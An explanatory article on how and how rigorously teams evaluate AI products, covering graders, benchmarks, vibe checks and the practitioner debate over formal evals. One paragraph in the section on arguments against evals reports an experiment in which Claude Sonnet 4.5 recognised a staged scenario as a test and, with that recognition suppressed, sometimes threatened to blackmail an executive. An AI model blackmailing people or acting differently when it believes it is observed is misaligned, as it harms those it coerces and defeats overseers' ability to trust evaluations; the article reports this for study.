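# Whether and how rigorously AI development teams should evaluate their systems

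## What counts as evaluating an AI system

An evaluation of an AI system, or "eval", is a deliberate, repeatable check of how well the system does something. Most of the systems discussed here run on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies that build products on these models use evaluations to find faults, compare versions and decide when a feature is ready for customers. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, also use evaluations to look for dangerous abilities before release.

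Teams disagree about how much evaluation they need. Many get by, at least for a while, on vibe checks, in which someone tries the system, reads the output and judges whether it seems right. Others rely on dogfooding, or using their own product in their daily work. Whether either method is enough depends partly on how the technology behaves and partly on what one means by evaluation.

### Why AI products are hard to test

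A test of ordinary software usually pairs an input with the one output the programmer expects. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) explains that a language model can produce different outputs from the same input, even when its "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly it picks its next word, is zero. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the effect on coding agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor. Each agent attempted the same 500 programming tasks ten times. Although nothing changed between runs, the share of tasks an agent solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. A team that tries a new version once and sees a two-point gain therefore cannot tell whether the new version is better.

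More than one output can be right. Two sentences may both name Paris as the capital of France in different words, but a test that looks for an exact match with one of them will fail the other. Some products have no reference answer. Chrome for Developers' *Introducing AI Evals*, a Google guide for people who build websites, gives the example of a tool that writes a company's motto and picks its colours.

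Changing a prompt (the text that tells the model what to do) to fix one feature can break another, because each instruction may influence every answer. Commey tried several prompts on two small open models, with 30 test cases for each kind of task. Stricter instructions about output format helped both models extract data from text. But when Commey added some generic rules to the user's prompt, one model went from passing 26 of the 30 cases that required cited sources to passing 9. Both models are old and weak by current standards, so the result is little guide to how large a drop to expect in today's products. It does show that a change that looks sensible can badly harm one feature while the team is checking another.

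These problems are worse with agents. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that an agent may misread an instruction in its first step and build on the mistake for dozens more steps, so that the fault shows only at the end.

### One evaluation, from task to decision

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, defines a *task* as a single test case with a starting point and a criterion of success. *LedgerAgent* (2026), a paper on keeping customer-service agents within policy, reproduces a task from τ²-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service tasks. In it, a customer wants to return a tablet that cost $989.70 and have the money refunded to a Mastercard. The shop's policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's profile, and this customer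 paid by gift card. The agent should decline to use the Mastercard and refund the money to the gift card.

Each attempt at the task is a *trial*, in which a second language model plays the customer. The team runs several trials because the agent may behave differently each time. Each trial produces a *transcript*, the full record of messages and tool use, and an *outcome*, the final state. Here the outcome is whether the shop's database shows $989.70 on the gift card. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026) stresses that an agent's claim to have issued a refund does not prove that any money moved.

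The *grader* is the code, person or model that decides whether the trial passes. Code can look up the refund in the database. It is fast, cheap and consistent, but it may fail a good result that its author did not foresee. People can judge whether the agent was clear and courteous, but they are slower and cost more. An LLM judge, which is a language model with written marking instructions, can assess the same qualities across thousands of transcripts, but it also makes mistakes, and Anthropic advises teams to check its marks against those of human experts. In Anthropic's refund example, code confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity and processed the refund, and an LLM judge marks the agent's empathy and explanation.

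The team then turns the passes and failures into a *score*, which can vary a good deal depending on how the team calculates it. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, four times on each retail task in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. It succeeded in 79% of trials, at least once on 92% of the tasks, and all four times on only 58% of them. So on about a third of the tasks, the same agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed at the same request. The 92% may satisfy a programmer who can rerun an agent until the code works, but it should not satisfy a shop whose customers each get one attempt.

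The last part is the *decision*. If the shop had set a 95% success rate in advance as the minimum for release, the shop would now hold the agent back, or perhaps let it draft refunds for an employee to approve.

All of this is offline evaluation, in which the team tests a change on a stored set of cases before it reaches users. Online evaluation measures quality in live use, through monitoring or user feedback. In an A/B test, one form of online evaluation, the team randomly gives some users the old version and others the new one and compares the results. According to Anthropic, offline tests are quick and put no user at risk, but they create false confidence if the cases do not resemble real use. Monitoring shows real behaviour, but it reveals problems only after users have run into them, and an A/B test can take weeks and needs plenty of traffic.

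Teams also write offline tests with different aims. The shop might collect hard requests that the agent mostly fails, to give its engineers a target when developing a new ability. It also keeps a set of requests that the agent should nearly always handle correctly, and reruns them after every change to catch regressions, which are things the agent used to do well but now does worse. Once the agent has mastered the hard requests, the team can move them into the regression set.

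### A model, a product and a danger

The refund test concerns a whole product. Much published evaluation concerns the model alone, usually on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that lets people compare one model with another. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the relation between the two in a formula:

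B = f(M, S, C)

An AI system's behaviour in use depends on the model, the scaffolding around it (such as its prompt, memory, tools and interface), and the context, including the users and whoever oversees the system. Testing the model cannot establish how the system will behave unless the scaffolding and context stay fixed, and in real products they seldom do. For example, two medical tools that run on the same model would have the same benchmark score for that model. But when asked about a drug interaction, one answers immediately, while the other has instructions to ask first about the patient's history, medicines and allergies.

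A team also cannot assume that scaffolding that works with one model will work with another. Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three leading models the same instructions to help users verify their answers. The instructions raised one model's score to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another's.

Palia and colleagues at Microsoft conclude that a product may inherit a risk from its model even when a verdict on the model's safety doesn't apply to the product. That verdict can overstate or understate the product's risk. Strict access controls may stop a manipulated model from doing any damage, while a model that was harmless as a chatbot gains new ways to do harm once a shop lets it move money. The paper argues from experience rather than reporting a study, though the point hardly needs a study to support it.

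Product quality and safety are separate questions at every level of testing. Quality concerns whether the assistant does its job, and the average over ordinary customers usually matters most. Safety testing before release checks whether the system could cause serious harm, and one case may be enough to act on. Palia and colleagues give the example of a model that provides usable help with a chemical weapon, where a single verified instance can justify restricting access, however rare such answers are. But finding no harmful answers in a finite number of attempts does not show that a model is safe, because a determined attacker can keep searching after the testers stop.

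The two kinds of testing also require testers to handle the model differently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government testing programmes from nine countries and the European Union. Much of the advice in its *Best Practice* (2026) concerns "capability elicitation", which means adjusting prompts and settings to bring out what a model can do, because a clumsy prompt may hide an ability that a more patient user would find. A product team, by contrast, mostly wants to know how the system performs under the prompts and settings its customers will get.

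### Three definitions

People who argue about whether teams need evals often have different activities in mind. Husain and Shankar (2025), who teach a paid course on evals, define evaluation in *Q: What are AI Evals?* as "the systematic measurement of quality". Each eval checks one behaviour on relevant examples and returns a score or a structured review. Anthropic's guide defines an eval more narrowly, as giving an AI system an input and applying grading logic to its output, and concentrates on automated tests that a team can run during development without real users. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of people who build LLM products, has the broadest definition of the three. It defines evaluation as the process through which teams assess a system's fitness for the product's intended goals, from early trials to monitoring after launch,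 and explicitly includes vibe checks.

Suppose five engineers build a note-taking assistant and test it only by using it all day and fixing whatever annoys them. This counts as evaluation under van der Maden and colleagues' definition, because the engineers are finding out whether the product serves its purpose, but not under Anthropic's, because they have no stored inputs or grading logic and are themselves real users. Anthropic lists this use of one's own product, known as dogfooding, along with manual testing and intuition, among the ways a team can make progress before it builds evals.

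The key word in Husain and Shankar's definition is "systematic". A complaint over lunch does not count as a measurement. But if engineers reviewed fifty logged sessions every Friday and marked each against the same list of faults, it would be hard to deny that they were measuring quality, and their check would also be deliberate and repeatable. The claim that every successful team already evaluates its system can therefore be true in the broad sense of "evaluate" but false in the narrow one.

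The International Network officially defines an evaluation more narrowly still in one respect, as a set of tasks presented to a model, which leaves out the surrounding product. It calls an evaluation "automated" when no human judges the individual answers, whereas Anthropic uses "automated" for tests that software runs without real users.

### The parts of rigour

Rigour is the degree to which an evaluation's design justifies the decision based on it. The same test can be rigorous enough for one purpose and useless for another. One wrongly paid refund is enough reason to repair the agent, but it doesn't show how often the agent pays wrongly. Rigour also has several parts, and a team can improve one while neglecting the rest. For example, a thousand cases marked by an LLM judge whose accuracy nobody has checked may support a decision less well than forty marked by the shop's own refund staff.

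**Coverage of real use.** Dogfooding covers uses that resemble the team's own work well, but it covers other uses poorly. Anthropic suggests drawing cases from bug reports and support requests, and including situations where the system should not act. For example, if a refund test contains only valid claims, an agent that approves every claim will get a perfect score. Teams still have to judge how much coverage is enough. Engineers can measure what share of an ordinary program's code their tests run, but Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted equivalent for agents.

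**Number of cases.** Anthropic considers 20 to 50 tasks a good start because early changes tend to have large effects. Commey proposes 100 examples as a practical minimum for an early product. Both figures are rules of thumb. The number a team needs depends on how small a difference it has to detect and how many times it repeats each case.

**Validity of the grader.** A grader can give precise, consistent results that are wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) showed that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent running on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks asked for impossible things, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counted leaving the database unchanged as success. Cao and colleagues examined how agents had reached the results that τ-bench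 passed and found that 27% to 78% of the successes concealed violations, such as a broken policy or false information given to the customer. They used GPT-5 as the judge, so any errors it made affect those rates. Still, the finding counts against Anthropic's advice that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took, since a refund agent's path includes checking who is asking for the money.

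Graders can also be too strict. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991. Anthropic reports that the score rose to 95% after fixes to the test and a switch to less restrictive scaffolding.

**The pass mark is set beforehand.** Van der Maden and colleagues treat the threshold for "good enough" as a separate decision from what to measure and how. A team that picks the threshold after seeing the score can always find one that the product meets. The International Network recommends preregistration, in which testers agree on objectives and methods before collecting results. It also tells them to adjust prompts on one set of cases and report the score on another they have not seen. Otherwise they may only be measuring how well they fitted the prompt to the questions.

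**Independence of the tester.** The engineer who wrote the prompt knows which requests it handles well, and usually wants to release the system. Palia and colleagues would have an independent reviewer, or one from another part of the company, test whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Some organisations go further and bring in outside evaluators, for whom the International Network wrote its guidance. But outsiders know less about the shop's customers than its support staff do, so their tests may cover less of what customers ask unless the team gives them real cases to use.

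## Practitioners' arguments for and against formal evaluations

Between 2024 and 2026, people who build AI products argued in blog posts, on podcasts and on X about whether teams need formal evaluations ("evals"), with stored test cases and written criteria. *The Return of the Eval* (2026), an article from a firm that builds evals for clients, divides the dispute into three periods. At first the industry recommended evals to everyone, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called them "surprisingly often all you need". A backlash followed in 2025, after teams had spent weeks labelling test cases by hand and new models had then removed the failures they were testing for. By mid-2026 many teams had settled on a smaller practice that starts from a few dozen real examples.

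Most of the arguments on both sides rest on experience rather than measurement, so much depends on whether their conclusions follow.

### Arguments for formal evaluations

Anthropic's main argument is that a team with stored tests can rerun them before releasing an update and compare the results. Without such tests, the team has to wait for users to report that the agent feels worse, reproduce each complaint by hand, fix it and hope that nothing else has broken. It also cannot tell a real decline from the usual variation between runs. The argument assumes that changes often do damage where developers are not looking, which Commey's experiment with prompts supports. It also assumes that the stored tests would reveal the damage, which critics doubt.

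*Thoughts on Evals*, by Raindrop, which sells monitoring for AI agents, objects that a stored set of test cases mostly contains failures the team already knows about. Real users make unexpected requests, and an agent that works for hours can fail in ways nobody thought to test. Raindrop argues that careful testing made sense when companies shipped software on CD-ROMs and a bug could take years to fix, but that engineers can now repair a web product in minutes. It would keep about 100 cases to catch known faults, then give the new version to a small share of users and watch for signs of trouble, such as frustrated messages or an agent stuck in a loop.

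Raindrop is right about unknown faults, but its method still relies on users to encounter them, and a small product may need a long time to learn whether a new model is better. Raindrop says that A/B tests take hours and suggests sending 1% of users to a new model. In O'Reilly's *Evals Are NOT All You Need*, Reganti and Badam imagine a support bot that handles 5,000 conversations a day and succeeds in 95% of them. One percent of that traffic is 50 conversations a day, with two or three failures. If the new model halved the failure rate, the team would see about one fewer failure per day, which it could not distinguish from chance after a single day.

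The two methods also work well together. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends using offline tests to pick the most promising versions and A/B tests to find out whether users benefit. If a version scores higher on the offline tests but doesn't benefit users, the team learns that its grader was measuring the wrong thing.

Another argument is that writing tests forces a team to decide what success means. Anthropic points out that two engineers can read the same specification and make different assumptions about an unusual request. A test case removes the ambiguity because someone has to mark the answer right or wrong. The video-editing company Descript reduced success for its agent to three requirements: don't break things, do what the user asked, and do it well. Ankur Goyal, chief executive of the evals company Braintrust, goes further in an interview titled *Evals are the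 new PRD*. A PRD (product requirements document) is a product manager's description of what engineers should build, and Goyal thinks an eval does this job better because engineers can measure the software against it.

However, teams often do not know what success means until they have watched the system fail. On Lenny's Podcast (2025), Shankar described a study in which she watched developers check language model output. Even experienced developers changed their minds about what was good as they read more, and they noticed kinds of failure they would never have thought of in advance. Husain (2026), in *Case Study*, describes Nova Escola, a Brazilian education non-profit that was building a lesson planner. The team wrote its marking criteria before analysing any errors. Most of the failures those criteria covered never appeared, so the team spent time labelling data it did not need. It also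 built an eval to catch lesson plans with two learning goals instead of one, when a simple fix would have been enough.

A definition of success written too early may be wrong. Husain and Shankar recommend doing error analysis before writing evals, whereas Anthropic tells teams to start writing evals early, while product requirements still translate easily into test cases. A team can do some of both by running a prototype on invented requests, reading the outputs and basing its first tests on them. But this weakens Goyal's idea of the eval as a specification, since engineers would get the full specification only after building something.

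Evals may also help teams adopt new models faster. According to Anthropic, teams without them face weeks of testing when a better model comes out, while teams with them can adjust their prompts and upgrade in days. Descript engineers report in Anthropic's *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (2026) that replaying real user projects gives them results on quality, cost, speed and errors in under six hours per model change. Goyal adds that tests outlast most of the product, because an agent's design may be out of date in a few months while a record of what users are trying to do stays useful.

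Fast tests are useful only if they predict how a model will perform for real users. The description of another talk at the same conference, Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026), states that most teams with AI products cannot build such tests. A much better model can also make the old tests obsolete. *Eval Theatre* (Steve, 2026), a blog post for product managers, warns that nobody may notice, because the tests still produce scores even when the scores no longer mean anything.

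Old tests are therefore better at ruling out a new model than at showing that it is good. If the new model fails requests that its predecessor handled, the team has a reason to wait, even if the new model does other things better. Descript's figure of six hours is a fast turnaround for that decision, but it does not measure how often the decision was right.

Husain (2024) claims in *Your AI Product Needs Evals* that unsuccessful AI products almost always share one root cause, a failure to build robust evaluation systems. He reasons that success depends on how fast a team can improve its product, and that a team that cannot measure quality does not know which of its changes helped. His main example is Rechat's assistant for estate agents, which stopped improving until its developers built an evaluation system.

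Even if Husain is right about the failures he saw, they do not show that weak evaluation was the cause. If nine in ten failed products had no evals, but the same was true of successful products, a lack of evals would not explain the failures. Husain was working as a consultant, and companies often hire consultants when they are in trouble, so he may have seen few products that succeeded without help. A badly run team might also neglect evaluation but fail for some other reason.

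Some companies have reportedly succeeded without rigorous testing. Although Chaves writes for the evals company LangWatch, he recalls in *Are evals dead?* that he worked at one very successful software company that tested everything and another that tested nothing. The host who interviewed Goyal said that some of his earlier guests had built AI features on vibe checks alone, and that these features had helped their companies reach valuations of $500 million to $1 billion. These accounts suggest that a product can succeed without evals, which doesn't contradict Husain, because he was talking about failures.

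The programmer Simon Willison defends a narrower claim. In a comment on Husain and Shankar's *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* (2025), he calls a robust approach to evals the most important difference between reliable, well-engineered AI systems and those whose makers just hope they work. This claim is easier to believe because it concerns reliability rather than commercial success. The distinction matters because evaluation can take so much time. Husain reports in the same document that he and his colleagues spent 60% to 80% of their development time on error analysis and evaluation, mostly on understanding failures rather than building automated checks. Upkeep may take much less time. Lenny's Podcast's *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders* advertises a method that takes 30 minutes a week after the initial setup.

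### Arguments against them

Critics often say that a product can pass its tests and still be bad. Reganti and Badam describe a support bot that does well on the expected questions about returns and delivery times. Then a customer asks whether she can return an item after her dog has chewed the box. Others put two problems in one message or mix English with Spanish, and by the sixth month people are asking different questions than they did in the first month. Maggie Konstanty, who builds food-ordering and shopping agents at the internet company Prosus, argues in MLOps.community's *It's 2026, and We're Still Talking Evals* (2026) that you can learn almost nothing from "95% accurate" about whether an agent works in the real world. Even Goyal concedes that a product will often pass its eval and still be poor, and he expects the product manager to improve the eval when that happens.

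This is a good objection to relying on tests alone, which Brockman comes close to recommending in his slogan. It is a weaker objection to having tests, because a failed test can be useful even when a passed one proves little. A refund agent that passes 50 cases may still mishandle the next customer, but if it fails ten of the 50, the team knows enough to hold it back.

The objection is stronger in safety testing, where developers want a pass to mean that a model is safe. Steve describes an Anthropic experiment that tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail an executive in a staged scenario. It did not, but its internal activity showed that it represented the scenario as fictional. When the researchers suppressed the activity linked to recognising a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Steve doubts that this matters much for testing ordinary business products.

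Alex Reibman founded AgentOps, a start-up that raised money to sell evals. In *Evals are a scam. And we're being gaslit into believing they aren't*, he argues that quality is so specific to each product that no outside company can measure it. Vendors nevertheless offer everyone much the same scores for correctness, toxicity or relevance. He thinks most teams would do better with logging (keeping records of what the system did), their own quality assurance and good taste. A friend at an AI voice company told him that the company doesn't buy evals because they are too central to the product to hand to a vendor.

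Advocates of evals mostly agree with him about ready-made scores. Husain warned against generic evaluation frameworks in 2024. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, also from his website, describes teams that celebrated a 10% better "helpfulness score" while their users still struggled with basic tasks. Chaves calls such scores useless but thinks good tools can save time for a team that writes its own tests.

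Reibman's example also undermines his title. A consumer goods company wanted to try out product ideas on simulated customers instead of paying to survey real ones. To check the simulation, the company could put the same questions to a large sample of people and to language models playing them, then compare the answers with a chi-squared test, which shows whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. This comparison has stored inputs and a method of grading, so it is an eval even under Anthropic's narrow definition. The example shows that a team need not buy evals and that a spreadsheet may be enough, but it doesn't show that the team can do without evals.

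His appeal to taste is harder to answer. He describes an AI video-editing company that needs experienced editors to rank its output, and says they will all disagree about what quality means. Anthropic advises teams to write test cases on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and creative work may offer few of those. But the disagreement is just as much a problem for a quality assurance department that relies on taste. Someone still has to decide whose taste counts, and if that decision is written down, other people can at least apply it.

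Some developers defend vibe checks by saying that nearly everyone relies on them, even if they don't admit it in public. That is usually a guess, and a common practice can still be a bad one. Their better argument is that someone who has worked with a model every day for weeks develops a feel for its strengths and weaknesses, and can often tell quickly whether a rival would suit them better. This is plausible for large differences, but much less so for a two-point change in the success rate or for damage to a feature the person did not try. Goyal thinks vibe checks are a good way to start, but not enough once many people are using the product and many colleagues are changing it.

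By 2026 some critics had a different complaint, that teams had built evals and then ignored them. Steve believes that most serious AI products now have a set of tests, but that many of these have never caught a fault or affected a decision. A score may go from 0.71 to 0.74 without anyone knowing what either number means. He suggests that a team check its evals by putting an old bug back into a copy of the product to see whether the score falls, and by comparing its LLM judge's marks with a person's. He also suggests asking whether anyone who knows the field helped write the tests, and whether the team can name the last decision that changed because of a result.

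His example of expert help is Teresa Torres, who built an AI coach for people learning to interview customers. The coach sometimes suggested questions that were too general, such as one about a typical morning. Torres knew that these questions nearly always contain words like "usually" or "typically", so a short piece of code could catch almost all of them, where an engineer might have used an LLM judge.

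Steve says he is arguing against bad evals, but one of his checks may wrongly reject good ones. A regression test that has not changed a decision for a year may be worthless, or there may have been no regressions. Reintroducing the old bug is a fairer check because it distinguishes these cases. Steve also bases his picture of the industry on a summer of reading rather than a count, although the interviews by van der Maden and colleagues suggest a similar gap between results and action.

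Reganti and Badam want to replace talk of "evals" with a continuous process. They complain that people who tell a team to build evals usually mean LLM judges, which are useless unless the team has checked them against human judgement and acts on the results. In their process, a team tests before release, then picks out and reads conversations that look unusual or in which users seem frustrated. It turns new kinds of failure into tests and retires tests that every version passes. Yan makes a similar case in *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*, though he recommends evals. He wants teams to form a hypothesis about why each failure happens and test it with an experiment, which he says no purchased tool will do for them.

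Few advocates of evals would object to any of this. Anthropic itself combines evals with monitoring, A/B tests and user research. Reganti and Badam's process also needs formal tests, and the team adds more each time it finds a new failure. The main difficulty is that a team of five may not have the resources for the whole process, and their article gives little guidance on which part to leave out.

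### The debate between Goyal and Ubl

In December 2025, Goyal debated Malte Ubl of Vercel, which makes tools for web developers, on the podcast Latent Space. Vercel uses Braintrust's platform, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *How Braintrust uses AI agents, evals, and CI to ship better software*, so the debate was between a vendor and someone from one of its customers. A published summary of the episode, *The Great Evals Debate* (2025), does not attribute its points to either man and records little outright disagreement.

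The discussion placed vibe checks, A/B tests and evals on a single scale of effort, with vibe checks taking almost none and rigorous evals taking a lot. The best teams deliberately choose how much effort to put into each and keep checking whether it is worthwhile. This is more useful than asking whether evals are necessary, since a team can accept every argument for them and still have more valuable work to do.

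The debate also covered why coding agents may be a poor model for other products. Software is unusually easy to check, though some tasks, such as reorganising a large codebase or judging how a web page looks, are harder to check. A company like Anthropic can also develop its model and its coding agent together, with colleagues who write evals for both, while an outside company has to build on whatever model is available to it.

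The summary describes teams moving away from trying to assemble a complete "golden dataset" of ideal answers for offline tests. Good teams now find a failure in their logs, reproduce it offline, try fixes and check them against their other cases before release. This partly answers Raindrop's objection, because the cases come from real use, but it does not help with failures that haven't happened yet.

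A company can also write evals for its own field and give them to AI labs, hoping that the next model will do better on them. This use hardly comes up elsewhere in the dispute. The summary mentions tests for Next.js, Vercel's framework for building websites, and Goyal says that Braintrust already helps customers collect evals to share with labs. Sharing evals probably matters most to companies large enough for a lab to notice.

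### Does everyone already evaluate?

Critics of evals often cite Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because one of its developers reportedly said that the team went by vibes instead. Shankar replied on Lenny's Podcast that such teams are evaluating anyway. Their product depends on a model that colleagues have already tested on many coding benchmarks. They probably also monitor how people use the product, use it themselves and report anything that seems wrong to the person who can fix it. "All of this is evals," she said. She added that she did not know what the Claude Code team did but would bet that it did something like this.

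Her point about benchmarks does little to support her argument, because every product built on the same model benefits from the same benchmark tests, including the products that fail. Husain also said later in the conversation that general benchmarks tend not to correlate with tests of a particular product.

The rest of Shankar's answer depends on how much the word "evals" covers. She contrasts teams that evaluate with a team that makes a product and never looks at it again. Only a team like that would make the claim that everyone evaluates false, and there can be very few of them. Goyal defines the word even more broadly. He counts a vibe check as an eval in which the developer's brain does the scoring, and on that basis he calls the claim that Claude Code had no evals "factually incorrect".

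By Goyal's definition, anyone who has tried their own product has done an eval. Every successful team then does evals, but so does nearly every team that fails, so evals can't explain why some teams succeed and others fail. The definition also weakens the advice to "do evals", because a developer who only tries things out can reply that she already does. Such a loose definition would be dangerous in safety testing, because a company could chat with a new model for an afternoon and announce that it had evaluated the model's ability to help make weapons.

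Husain remarked on the podcast that many people who say they dogfood a product do not use it intensively enough to learn from it. If he is right, some kinds of checking do not count, and Shankar's claim could be made stricter to say that teams which succeed without written tests still collect failures and deal with them in some regular way. This would be worth testing by asking a team what it records and what it does with complaints. Shankar's bet about Claude Code is a guess of this sort. The critics had a point about written tests, however, since Anthropic says that Claude Code began with feedback from employees and users and added evals later.

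So her reply rebuts the conclusion she fears beginners will draw from Claude Code, that a team need not study its failures. It does not explain why an engineer who already studies failures every day should also write tests.

Chaves calls it "petty" to insist that manual evaluation is evaluation too, and would rather ask whether teams should write their evals down. The two sides are fairly close on that question. Raindrop would keep about 100 test cases, and Reganti and Badam would start with 10 to 50 examples, similar to Anthropic's 20 to 50 tasks. They disagree more about what to do next. Husain would keep adding tests as new failures appear, whereas Raindrop would put the effort into monitoring real use, and Reibman into people who can recognize good work. They also disagree about how much a team may leave to be discovered after release, and the answer will differ between a tool that suggests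 company mottos and one that gives medical advice.

### Who sells what

Almost everyone in this dispute sells something that their argument recommends.

| Who | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Husain and Shankar | For evals that a team designs itself | A paid course with over 5,000 students; Husain has also worked as a consultant |
| Goyal | For evals, with vibe checks as a start | Braintrust's evals platform |
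| Chaves | For evals where the product needs them | LangWatch's evaluation tools |
| Anthropic | For evals, added to other methods | AI models, which customers can adopt sooner if they can test them quickly |
| Raindrop | For monitoring, with a small set of tests | A monitoring service |
| Reibman | Against buying evals; for logging and taste | AgentOps's tools for developers of agents |
| Reganti and Badam | For a wider quality process | A course on AI products; Reganti also consults, and Badam works on OpenAI's coding agent |

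Reibman makes the charge of self-interest in the most detail. He calls the evals companies "Merchants of Complexity" and says that their courses, e-books and webinars sound impartial but always end by recommending their own framework and the software that goes with it. There was money in the business. Latent Space's *Production AI Engineering starts with Evals* counted well over 60 funded start-ups selling tools for running language models in products, and reported that Braintrust had raised $36 million. Some of the writing also fits his description. Yan's essay ends with a discount code for Husain and Shankar's course, and *The Return of the Eval* advises most teams to start with a vendor.

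The critics also have commercial interests. Reibman appears to be arguing against his own product, but he also says that evals companies really sell logging, which he tells teams they need. Raindrop admits that it has an incentive to believe in monitoring. In *A/B Tests over Evals* (2025), a forum thread about Raindrop's attack on Braintrust, one commenter compared the two companies to rival sellers of shovels in a gold rush. Dismissing every argument from someone with a product to sell would leave very few on either side.

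People can be right about what they sell, and some of these sellers have seen more AI products than anyone else. Their commercial interests matter most when readers have to take their word for a claim. Husain's statement about failed products, for example, draws on consulting work that outsiders cannot inspect. Goyal's report that people run about ten times as many evals as a year earlier shows that evals are popular but doesn't show that they work. But anyone can check Raindrop's reasoning that a stored set of known failures will miss unknown ones, so Raindrop's interests hardly matter there.

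Some of these people also say things that could cost them business. Husain tells readers to use the tools they already have instead of buying fancy ones. Raindrop says it needs evals to change its own product without breaking it. Anthropic admits that new teams can get surprisingly far without evals. These admissions don't prove much, since sounding reasonable is also good marketing, but they are better evidence than the same people's sales pitches.

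## Conditions under which lighter evaluation is defended

Even people who sell evaluation courses and tools accept that some teams can manage with less testing. They and their critics offer five main reasons: the model's maker has already tested it on the same kind of work, the team uses its own product all day, the product is still a prototype, mistakes are easy to undo, or a competent person checks every output before it takes effect. Each is a reason to expect informal checks to find enough faults. Each also stops being true at some point, possibly without the team noticing.

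### The model's maker has tested the same task

Shankar argued on Lenny's Podcast that Claude Code's developers could rely on coding benchmarks that colleagues had already run on the underlying model. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known example, gives an agent real bug reports from popular Python projects. According to Anthropic, a fix passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking any others. A team building on a model that scores well on such tests can assume ordinary programming skill and spend its time on other things.

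Even in programming, the maker's tests don't cover everything. The software engineer Sean Goedecke points out that the original SWE-bench covers only Python, and that open-source projects often differ from most programmers' work. He also suspects that AI companies train on material close to the tests, because the scores affect their share prices.

A larger gap is that the model maker's tests don't cover what the team adds to the model. Husain, in *AI Evals*, gives the example of an agent that cancels orders. Its developers need to know whether it picks the right order and waits for the cancellation to go through before confirming it to the customer. A high score on graduate-level science questions is almost no evidence of either, since the model's maker has never tried the shop's prompts, tools or data.

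Husain similarly considers public benchmarks a sensible start for a general-purpose coding agent, but says an agent with one narrow job needs tests of that job. So the maker's testing helps most when the product is general. In either case, it reduces how much the team has to test, but the team still has to check its own additions.

### The team are expert users

On the same podcast, Husain argued that coding agents differ from other AI products because the developer is also the expert and uses the product all day. Most teams have to collect outputs, have an expert judge them and report the results to an engineer. A programmer who sees her coding agent write a bad function does all of this at once. Husain thinks people have wrongly generalised from coding agents because they saw them before other AI products. Shankar added that engineers are used to trying out faulty tools, whereas few doctors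 want to spend their day collecting bad medical advice from an AI.

Claude Code's developers have made dogfooding fairly systematic. Willison noted in July 2026 that they give new features to Anthropic employees first and release only the ones that employees keep using. They still review critical changes by hand. Continued use is better evidence than a few enthusiastic comments, although people may keep using a feature that occasionally does damage they haven't noticed.

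The method works less well the more customers differ from staff. Anthropic's engineers can read the code that Claude Code writes, but a shopkeeper who uses it to build a website may accept code that an engineer would have rejected, so a fault that was harmless inside the company can do harm outside it. Customers also behave differently from staff. Husain has seen chatbots become confused because people send text messages in many short pieces, a problem developers could easily miss if they typed their test questions in full sentences.

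Dogfooding is therefore a poor way to test a customer support agent, even when the whole company takes part. Employees know the returns policy and what the agent can do, and they aren't missing a parcel. They will find some faults, but they can't tell how often customers encounter them.

### The product is an early prototype

Anthropic defends starting with 20 to 50 tasks when changes have large effects. If a new prompt cuts failures from 15 to two in 30 cases, the team hardly needs statistics to see that it helped. Husain sets a similar minimum, with one person who understands the users spending half an hour reading 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change.

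Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, would start with even fewer. In *We Iterate on Models. We Can Iterate on Evals, Too*, he suggests that five rough examples are enough to begin. The first test can also be partial. For a refund agent, it might check only that the agent calls the refund tool correctly and ignore what it writes to the customer. The team then improves the test until it agrees with a skilled person's judgment, meaning that a version the person finds much better should score much higher, and versions the person finds about equal should have close scores.

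Ng recommends that teams start with a small automated test instead of continuing to evaluate informally. He thinks teams rely on people reading outputs for too long, because they assume that an automated test needs 100 or 1,000 examples. He favours a small test because a team will actually build it, and he expects it to grow.

As the product improves, the remaining gains become smaller, and a few dozen cases are too few to detect them. Anthropic says mature agents may need larger and harder test sets. In Husain's experience, a reusable test set often grows to 100 or more examples. He also recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples for each kind of failure that an LLM judge has to recognise. In *successful language model evals*, the AI researcher Jason Wei asks for at least 1,000 examples, but he is discussing benchmarks for comparing models, where small differences matter.

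The argument from large effects also applies only to comparing one version with another. A prototype may improve visibly every week and still do something terrible once in 500 conversations, which 50 test cases would probably miss. Such failures hardly matter while only the developers use the prototype, but they do matter once customers depend on it, even if the company still calls it a beta.

### Mistakes are cheap, visible and reversible

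Chip Huyen, who advises companies on AI, explained on another episode of Lenny's Podcast why some managers decline to invest in evals. Two engineers working on evals might raise a feature's success rate from 80% to between 82% and 85%, but they could instead build a new feature that helps customers more. Huyen likes evals, but she accepts this reasoning for minor features, where a team can say "if it fails, then it fails". For products that operate at a large scale or could fail catastrophically, she wants teams to be "tyrannical" about what reaches users.

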